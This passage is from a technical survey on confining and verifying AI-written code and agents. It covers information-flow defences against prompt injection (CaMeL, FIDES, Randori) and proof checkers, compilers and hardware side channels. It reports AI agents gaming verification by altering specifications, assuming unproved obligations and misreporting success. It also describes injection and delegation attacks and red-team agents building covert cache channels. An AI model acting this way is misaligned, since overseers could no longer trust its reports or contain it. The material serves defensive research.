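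1. The privileged model writes these three lines before anyone opens the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in `message`, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call this record a capability, but it works like an IFC label.
3. The quarantined model finds the address. The interpreter stores it in `address` and records that it came from the email.
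4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy function, which examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

If Alice's email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to Eve, the system does not forward it, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. But the email could cause the quarantined model to return Eve's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written and send the message to Eve.

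Only the policy can prevent this. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would block Eve's address, but also Bob's real one, because both come from the same email. The task would then fail unless someone approved Bob's address.

The plan is itself AI-written code that runs without human review. To rely on CaMeL, a reviewer has to trust these parts instead, along with the computer beneath them:

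| Trusted part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | It loses track of where a value came from |
| Policy functions | They let private data go to any recipient |
| Tools and initial labels | A tool marks a public web page as trusted |
| User's request | The user pastes in text that an attacker wrote |

The privileged model's place in this list depends on the threat model. CaMeL keeps injected text away from it, but it could be an adversarial generator for other reasons, such as tampered training data. Under the labelling rules that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, text written directly into a plan counts as trusted. A hostile privileged model could therefore write Eve's address into the plan and satisfy the rule about trusted recipients. A rule about who may read the data could still stop it from sending private files to her.

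CaMeL's interpreter also has known gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that it labels a variable only when the program assigns a value to it. Fenton's three-line program from the 1970s therefore still leaks information, and a plan can reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some limit by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL also retries failed plans from ordinary Python code outside the interpreter. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit, so a program that keeps retrying could leak a whole secret. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text also made the value count as trusted. CaMeL's developers had not proved the design sound, and named formal treatment as future work.

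### FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, whereas FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after the previous one. Every value in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. When data combines two sources, only people on both sources' lists may read it.

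FIDES avoids tainting the context by hiding data from the *planner*, the model that plans the task. If the label of a tool's result is no more restrictive than the label of the context, FIDES shows the planner the result. Otherwise, it stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this for single fields, so the planner may be shown an email's date but not its text.

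Suppose the user wants the system to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the mail tool and receives only the name of a variable that holds the emails. It asks a second, isolated model to summarise that variable, receives the name of a variable that holds the summary, and passes that name to the Slack tool. The planner never reads the emails, so they cannot influence its decision to send a message or its choice of recipient.

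Other tasks require the planner to learn something. If the user wants a calendar entry only if the emails contain a meeting request, the planner has to know whether they do. FIDES can force the isolated model to answer true or false, and the planner then reads that single bit. The label also records the type of the answer, in order of how much information it can carry:

*true or false ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text*

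A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. This is a limited form of endorsement.

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct copying of secret data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

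Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability.

### AgentDojo results

AgentDojo also includes attacks that hide instructions in the data the agent's tools return. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against these attacks in 2025, using GPT-4o. The percentages are the shares of tasks completed when no attack was present, and the last row shows successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

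| | Basic agent | Basic agent with policy | FIDES without policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

With the policy on, both agents stopped every attack, but FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the other. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Hidden variables were not enough without a policy, because the planner could still open them.

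The test favoured FIDES because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels could not miss an attack. A company labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. The tested version also left out the constrained answers, so the test did not measure how well those work.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL developers' finding that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL processed almost three times as much text as the undefended agent. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori, which runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference.

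| System and model | Policy | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | On | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Sixteen tasks is a small sample, with margins of error of up to about 27 points either way, and some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish. But turning the policy on cut CaMeL's completion rate by nearly half with both models, and another group found that CaMeL with its policy on completed only 7 of 21 AgentDojo Slack tasks.

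In 97 of the rerun's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. Writing the plan first generally defeats such attacks, whatever the policy, so the remaining 47 combinations are a better test of the labels and the policy.

Randori completes more tasks because its privileged model is allowed to write endorsements into the plan before seeing any outside data. Without endorsements, its completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

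### Several agents, earlier checks and harder tests

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another. They asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, added a step to its plan and emailed the data out.

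Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models, using 949 attack cases for each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policies, so they measure only the separation of plan and data. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, which suggests this set of attacks can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

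Stronger models also lose less from the restrictions. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For those two, Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by less than one point more than CaMeL did.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect it, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends it to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe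 plans.

Newer tests are less favourable to these designs. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases, of which 17.5% succeeded without a defence. With CaMeL, only 2.5% succeeded, but it completed just 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a competing defence, allowed 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 cases, so the difference in security between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks performed poorly.

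All these benchmarks use attacks prepared in advance. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this method once made the twelve broken defences look strong too. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against permission rules, using a small open model. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the ordinary attacks at 4.2%. This is one attack on one related system, and nobody has yet tested CaMeL and FIDES systematically in this way.

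### What correct labels leave open

An agent can follow every label and still give a wrong answer. Costa and colleagues note that an email could trick the isolated model into returning an empty summary, which the agent would then deliver as usual. Similarly, in both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers met the same case and placed it outside their threat model. A label can show that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use the details in that file.

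Untrusted data can also affect which of a plan's permitted steps are run, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. If a plan schedules a meeting, sends an automatic reply or forwards the message depending on what an email contains, the email's author has some control over which of these happens. A fixed plan can therefore still let an attacker trigger its most harmful branch. In one banking task in the CaMeL rerun, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. Attacks succeeded this way when the policy was off.

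Some tasks, such as "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", can't be usefully planned until the agent has read the data. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right steps depend on the data. Hiding the data can also lead a planner to guess. In one test, the user asked FIDES to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the amounts but not the descriptions. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

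When a policy blocks a step, the system can ask the user to approve it, in which case the user performs the declassification or endorsement. Approving the address from Alice's email endorses it, which protects the user only if they know that the address is really Bob's. Frequent requests also tire people, and an attacker can word a message to make approval seem routine. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a planner that considers the policy when choosing its steps. It relied less on human oversight and completed more tasks than earlier planners that enforced the same policies but did not plan around them.

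Randori instead leaves endorsement to the privileged model. Each endorsement appears explicitly in the plan, so a reviewer can find it without reading the rest. But the model writes a new plan for every task, so the number of endorsements to review grows as the agent is used more.

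## Small proof checkers for proofs that AI writes

Isolation kernels, mediators and labels limit what AI-written code can do, but they cannot show that the code does its job. A proof can show this, and the AI system that writes the code can also write the proof. A *proof kernel*, the small core of a proof assistant, then checks the proof. If the proof kernel is correct, nobody has to trust the AI system or read the proof, but somebody still has to read the statement that was proved.

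### Code that arrives with its own proof

George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997 for computers that run programs from strangers. It works in four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory the host gives it.
2. The producer sends machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The host computes a logical formula from the code it received. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
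4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula, and the host runs the code.

If someone alters the code on the way, the host computes the formula for the altered code. The old proof then fails unless that code is safe too.

The verifier in software fault isolation accepts only code that contains particular protective instructions. Proof-carrying code can omit them. For example, a program that adds up 100 numbers needs no bounds checks while it runs if the proof establishes that it never reads past the hundredth. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host only checks its steps. The TCB contains the policy, the program that computes the formula to be proved, the proof checker and the hardware.

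### How a small kernel checks a long proof

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces proof assistants back to Automath, a 1967 formal language with a proof checker. Many later proof assistants follow a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for the LCF system. In this design, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the proof kernel can create. The kernel offers a few operations, each of which applies a rule of logic. For example, one operation takes the theorems *A* and *A implies B* and returns the theorem *B*.

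Other programs can search for a proof by any method, but they can create theorems only through these operations, much as a program in a capability system cannot make a capability out of ordinary data. A faulty search wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem. Isabelle, which seL4's developers used, works this way.

Automatic solvers usually reach their answers outside such a kernel. They can instead produce a *certificate*, a record that lets a separate checker confirm the answer. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables, *x* and *y*, and four conditions called clauses:

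| Number | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* |
| 2 | *x* or not *y* |
| 3 | not *x* or *y* |
| 4 | not *x* or not *y* |

A solver reports that the clauses are *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no choice of *x* and *y* makes all four true. Its certificate has two steps:

1. Add clause 5, "*x*", citing clauses 1 and 2. If *x* were false, clause 1 would make *y* true, and clause 2 would then be false. So *x* must be true.
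2. Add the *empty clause*, which nothing can satisfy, citing clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 is false.

Each step names the clauses it needs, in order, so the checker never has to search. A reader could also try all four combinations of *x* and *y*, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Certificates for large problems can still be very long. The largest that Philipp checked took up 4.6 gigabytes.

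### AI-written proofs about operating systems

seL4's original proof took about 20 person-years, and researchers now use it to test how well AI can write proofs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model on existing seL4 proofs. The model suggests a next step, Isabelle tries it, and other tools discard the result if they find a counterexample. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an automatic tool that comes with Isabelle, tries to finish the proof.

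This system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It did best on theorems with short human proofs. It solved about 20% of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, and the human proofs of all the theorems it solved make up only 36.2% of the lines in the full set of human proofs.

Scores on seL4 are hard to compare because each group chooses its own theorems. Another small model, AutoReal-Prover, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from files that the seL4 project lists as important. It had up to 256 attempts at each theorem and received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) uses a third set, of 223 theorems. In all three tests, people had already stated the theorems, so the tests do not measure whether AI could work out which invariants to prove. Most of the effort in the original project went into invariants.

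More recently, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify the whole of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Its programmers had not designed it for verification. In 102 days, the researchers and agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for each line of seL4's C code in 2009. They also found 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers did not have to inspect the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

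The proof covers several processor cores running at once, which none of seL4's proofs does. It applies to the finished binary, so the compiler is outside the TCB. xv6 also includes a file system, which seL4 leaves out. When people wrote proofs by hand, a kernel almost had to be as small as seL4. This result suggests that AI-written proofs could make a somewhat larger trusted core practical.

The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem limits what the system may do without requiring it to do anything, so a kernel that never responded would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out leaks from one program to another, whereas seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out such leaks except those through timing.

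### Whether proofs become cheap enough

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues on economic grounds that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. A proof is worth writing only if it costs less than the bugs it would prevent, and for most software it has cost more. Verifying seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code. Developers also have less reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

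AI could make proofs more worthwhile, because it reduces the work of writing them and produces more code that people would rather not review by hand. Kleppmann adds that proofs suit language models particularly well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He expects the hard part to become writing the right specification.

Some evidence suggests that writing proofs is starting to take less human work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the paper's author several months by hand. The author wrote none of the new proof, but had to explain the reasoning in a few places where the agent got stuck.

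Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, is less convinced. He wrote specifications for a small solver and had an agent write nearly all the code and proofs. This was much faster than writing both by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program alone. Generating the proofs often used up a week's AI allowance in under two days, and he guesses that they cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code.

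The agent also changed his specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Spiwack still had to read the code, because his specifications did not cover things like which algorithm the code used. This is one small experiment by someone whose employer sells programming expertise, as he acknowledges. Slow or ugly code matters less if the only question is whether the code can break a particular security property, but a changed specification matters just as much, because the proof may no longer establish that property.

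### Defects that passed every proof

Software can have serious defects even when the proofs about it are valid and easy to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes encryption and network software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for verification. The collection has 77,700 lines, including a 1,800-line component that a person wrote. A verification tool proved 49,280 separate obligations about the collection.

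Most of the software has been proved only to be free of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. A few parts, including the AES encryption routines, have also been proved functionally correct.

Three of the components took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model charges. One of them was an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. Supervising the agent on it took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version. Philipp concludes that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but this estimate is based on that single comparison.

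Two defects passed all their proofs:

- *FrodoKEM.* The agent wrote an encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test cases for the larger versions exposed it.
- *SSH.* The agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp's software communicated with OpenSSH.

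The verification tool worked correctly in both cases, but nobody had specified the property that the code violated. In another case, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. A person noticed the assumptions. After Philipp forbade them in the instructions, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

### Taking the solver out of the TCB

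Even when the specification is right, a claim that code is "verified" can depend on a very large program being correct. Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, turns a program and its specification into queries about whether anything could violate the specification, and relies on a solver called z3 to answer them. If z3 finds a violation, it can supply an example that anyone can check, but if it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violation is possible, there is nothing to inspect.

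z3 is large and changes quickly, and it has had dozens of bugs that led to wrong answers. An AI agent trained to obtain a passing verdict could learn to exploit one.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp tries to remove z3 from the TCB. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. The design has four main parts:

- *Certificates.* The agents extended z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. The answer counts only if a verified checker accepts the certificate.
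- *Two checkers for each format.* One comes from an Isabelle theory, with a proof that the certificates it accepts establish the answer. Other agents wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. Queries that involve fixed-width binary or floating-point numbers have only one checker.
- *Frozen specifications.* After review, software blocks the agents that write the code from changing the specification.
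- *Trust manifests.* Each program comes with a list of what remains trusted, such as unproved assumptions and the parsers that read input. A tool compares the assumptions in the code with the list and reports any difference.

The Rust checkers' own proofs came from Verus, which relies on z3. Philipp had the checkers examine the certificates for those proofs too. This isn't circular, because every certificate also had to pass a checker that does not depend on Verus.

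All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the single checker for binary and floating-point numbers accepted the other 16. Another tool confirmed the last step in the translation from program to query. Together, these checks took about as long as Verus took to verify the packages.

The perfect score does not predict how the system would do on other people's software. Of the queries, 3,533 came from the three checkers themselves. The other 17 packages were examples from Philipp's earlier tutorial and programs an agent had written to explore what Verus could do.

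A person reviewed only about 5,100 lines of specifications, including the copies for Verus, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. But the compilers must still be trusted, and so must up to 9,800 more lines of parsers, input and output code, and process tools that no person read.

### What the agents' own tests missed

To check Verus's translation, the agents had to write a formal description of the language Verus uses for its queries. Separate AI agents reviewed this description six times, and it failed four times, even though the original agents' validation tool had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer found that the system had certified a false result because two trusted programs read the same input differently, like the mismatched parsers described earlier.

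Philipp then tested the system with 61 deliberate defects:

| Target | Defects | Passed before fixes | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate checker and translation check | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools that enforce the process, such as frozen specifications | 17 | 14 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Philipp designed his fixes for these defects and a new variant might still pass. He first tried to use AI agents as attackers, but their safeguards stopped them, so the test covers only attacks that someone thought to list. Nearly all the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, so authors and reviewers may share blind spots.

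A more basic weakness of the process tools is that they run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could change them. They therefore fail the requirement that untrusted programs cannot alter a reference monitor. Philipp suggests using an operating system sandbox to put this protection outside the agents' control. A proof checker also needs confinement to protect it when the code's author can access the checker.

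### Bugs in the checkers themselves

A small checker is easier to get right than a solver, but its small size does not guarantee that it is correct. Philipp found bugs in three widely used certificate checkers that had no proof of correctness. Each accepted a false proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. One, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight, and then found a contradiction that did not exist. The verified checkers rejected all these false proofs.

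Proof kernels have had such bugs too. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL accepted certain circular definitions that let a user prove a false statement. Isabelle's developers later fixed this. An honest author is unlikely to stumble on such a bug while proving something else, but an adversarial generator could search for one. Checking the same proof with a second, separately written kernel would make such an attack harder.

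A correct checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored commands that cancel earlier assumptions, so it sometimes produced a valid proof for a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp's verified checker for basic logical formulas accepted one of these proofs because it had no access to the original problem.

Verus had a similar weakness. Philipp knew of three bugs in the version he used that let ordinary code pass with a false specification. The bugs affect an early stage of the translation, so z3 correctly answers a misleading query, and the certificate is valid even though the specification is false.

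### Reviewing specifications instead of code

When people stop reading code and proofs, they have to rely on the specification being *adequate*, meaning that it expresses everything they need. No tool can confirm this, because a tool has no independent access to what people need.

Philipp gives an example from his own work, a specification that requires a checker to accept only proofs of formulas that are unsatisfiable. A checker could satisfy this specification and still reject valid proofs whenever it received a secret signal, or copy its input to an outsider. Philipp did not build these backdoors, but argues that only a reviewer of the specification could prevent them. A stricter specification could require the checker to accept every valid proof. Confining the checker to a compartment with no channel to the outsider could stop the copying without any change to the specification.

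Copying a specification from an official standard can also introduce errors. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the standard for solver queries. The standard also contained a rule that, read literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

Tests can reveal some mistakes of this kind. Philipp's agents compared one specification with an existing solver on 958 small programs and found no differences. Such a test can show where a specification differs from existing software, but a person has to decide whether the software's behaviour is what users want.

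Reviewers also need to notice when a specification changes. Spiwack found that important statements were easy to overlook among thousands of lines of changing proofs, and recommends keeping them visibly separate. Freezing the specifications serves the same purpose if the agents cannot bypass the freeze.

How much reading this saves depends on the property being proved. seL4's abstract specification was more than half as long as its C code in 2009, so reading it instead of the code would have saved less than half the lines. If every AI-written program needs its own specification of correct behaviour, the reading grows with the number of programs. A safety policy like the one in proof-carrying code can stay the same for all of them, but meeting it doesn't show that a program gives the right results.

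## What lies beneath the kernel: compilers, hardware and timing

A compiler translates source code into machine code, firmware starts the computer, and the processor and memory carry out the instructions. If one of these layers behaves differently from how a proof models it, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the running machine. Most of the assumptions listed for seL4's proof concern these layers.

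### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean:

1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the result.
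3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the finished compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. A reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

Attackers have since used simpler versions. In 2015, tampered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, added malicious code to iPhone apps without the developers' knowledge. In 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had altered its network software during the build, and up to 18,000 customers had installed the altered version. An AI agent that can change the tools on a build machine has the same opportunity, even if people review all the source code it submits.

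Compilers also have ordinary bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325, found by compiling randomly generated programs.

### Checking the compiler's work

One defence is to prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that if the C language defines a source program's behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source allows. The Utah researchers found errors in CompCert's unverified parts, but in about six years of processor time they found no wrong translation by the verified part.

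An ordinary compiler has to compile CompCert, so a Thompson-style attack on that compiler could corrupt CompCert. CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, closes this gap. It compiled its own source inside a proof assistant, so its correctness theorem also covers the resulting executable.

A second defence is to check each output and leave the compiler untrusted, as seL4's developers do for some processors.

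David Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling* targets Thompson's attack directly. Let *A* be a suspect compiler, *s* its source, and *T* a second, unrelated compiler. Write *c(X, s)* for the machine code that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The tester first compiles *s* with *T*. The result, *c(T, s)*, contains different instructions from *A* but should behave the same way, so the tester uses it to compile *s* again. If *A* came from compiling *s* with itself, and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, then:

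*c(c(T, s), s) = A*

Even a one-bit difference needs an explanation. An attacker who put a backdoor in *A* would also have to put a matching one in *T* to pass the test. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, in 2009.

*Reproducible builds* extend the comparison to ordinary software. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as dates and folder names, so that independent people can compile the same source and compare the results. This would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds if somebody outside the company could rebuild the software, but it would not expose a backdoor in the source package. In 2024, an attacker hid one in the build script and test files of XZ Utils, a compression library, so two people who built that package under the same conditions would both have got the backdoor.

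| Defence | What it establishes | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code does only what the source allows | Proof checker, formal definitions of C and assembly language, the compiler that built CompCert, assembler, linker |
| CakeML | The same, including for the compiler itself | Proof checker, formal definitions of the language and processor, input and output code |
| Checking each output | One binary matches its source | Solvers, translation tools, processor model |
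| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler's binary matches its source | The compiler's source, the absence of a matching backdoor in the second compiler |
| Reproducible builds | Several builders got the same binary | The source, any tools the builders share |

### Processors, firmware and memory

Even a correct binary depends on the processor, and processors have bugs, which manufacturers list as *errata*. In 1997, users discovered that a single invalid instruction could freeze Intel's Pentium processors. Any program could execute it without going through an isolation kernel's permission checks. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed a worse flaw, called GhostWrite. On certain RISC-V processors made by T-Head, some instructions wrote directly to physical memory, bypassing the protection that keeps programs apart. A confined program on such a chip could overwrite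 the isolation kernel, even one with a complete proof.

Many computers also contain a second computer that the main operating system does not control. Intel's Management Engine has its own processor and software, and can run while the main computer is off. In 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw in the remote management feature that runs on it, and researchers showed that an attacker could log in by sending an empty response to the password check. Later that year, Intel disclosed other flaws that could let an attacker run code inside the engine.

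Boot firmware runs before the isolation kernel and can change the kernel as it loads. In 2023, the security company Binarly described LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the code that many PCs use to display a manufacturer's logo at startup. An attacker who could replace the logo with a malformed image could run code before the operating system started.

A proof about software normally assumes that a stored value stays the same until a program changes it, but faults in memory chips can break this assumption. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now known as *Rowhammer*. They found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

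In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client, a sandbox whose small verifier checks machine code before it runs. The verifier correctly accepted their program, but the program then flipped bits in its own code until a safe jump became unsafe. Manufacturers added protections to newer memory, but *Blacksmith* (2022) reports bit flips in all 40 of the newer memory modules tested.

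### How a shared cache carries a message

Hardware can also leak data while working exactly as its manual describes. A *cache* is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Programs that share a processor usually share its caches, and one program can affect another's speed by pushing its data out. Suppose the invoice program wants to leak a password to another program on the same machine. They can send one bit at a time:

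1. The receiver reads a large block of its own memory, which fills the cache.
2. To send a 1, the invoice program reads enough of its own memory to push out some of the receiver's data. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its block again and times it. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Neither program touches the other's memory or makes a forbidden request, so every access check succeeds.

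*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes a channel of this kind built on seL4, which worked even after the two programs were given separate parts of the cache. The sender made different system calls, and each loaded different parts of the kernel's code into the cache. The channel carried about 395 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in under a second or a 2,000-character invoice in about 40 seconds.

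This is a covert channel, because the sender cooperates. In a *side channel*, the sender leaks information unintentionally. Ge and colleagues also reproduced a side-channel attack in which a program attacked GnuPG, an encryption program, from a different processor core. The time between GnuPG's accesses to one part of the cache revealed the bits of its secret key.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents in its red-team tests could, when asked, communicate between separate microVMs through shared hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

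### What Spectre changed

Designers used to consider covert channels a lesser threat because they need a cooperating program inside the system. The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, showed that an attacker can make correct code leak data through such a channel.

To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. Suppose a trusted program reads entry *i* of a list only if *i* is less than 16. An attacker supplies valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then supplies 5,000. The processor reads whatever secret byte lies at that position and uses it to choose another address to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the secret byte by timing reads.

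The source code contains the right check, and a proof that the program never reads past the end of the list would still be valid. The attack works because the real processor performs the forbidden read, which never happens in the proof's model of the processor.

### Time protection

An operating system could prevent these leaks by making sure that nothing one program does affects another's speed. Ge and colleagues call this *time protection* and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Programs belong to security domains, and the kernel separates the domains in five ways:

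- *It divides the large caches.* The address of a page of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the system can give each domain pages that use different parts. Engineers call these parts *colours*.
- *It clears the small caches* and the processor's other stored history whenever it switches domains.
- *It gives each domain its own copy of the kernel*, which closes the system-call channel.
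- *It makes every switch take the same time.* Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain changed more data, which could itself carry a message. The kernel therefore always waits until a fixed time has passed, about 60 microseconds in the tests.
- *It blocks other domains' interrupts*, because a program could otherwise set a timer to interrupt its neighbour as a signal.

The number of colours in a cache is *S / (wP)*, where *S* is the cache size, *P* is the page size, and *w* is the number of places where the cache can store any given item. The x86 test machine had a 256-kilobyte second-level cache, with *w* = 8 and 4-kilobyte pages, so the kernel had eight colours to share out. The first-level data cache held 32 kilobytes and had only one colour, so the kernel could not divide it and had to clear it.

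The costs were modest:

| Measurement | x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch domains, unprotected | 0.2–0.5 microseconds | 0.7–1.6 microseconds |
| Switch domains, time protection | 30 microseconds | 27–31 microseconds |
| Switch domains, clearing every cache | 271 microseconds | 414 microseconds |
| Send a message between programs | Within 1% of the original | 13–15% slower |
| Run test programs with half the cache | 0.1–5.5% slower | 0.3% slower to 2.0% faster |

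The switching times leave out the fixed wait, but the last row includes it. Some programs ran faster because the attacking program running alongside them could no longer push their data out of the cache.

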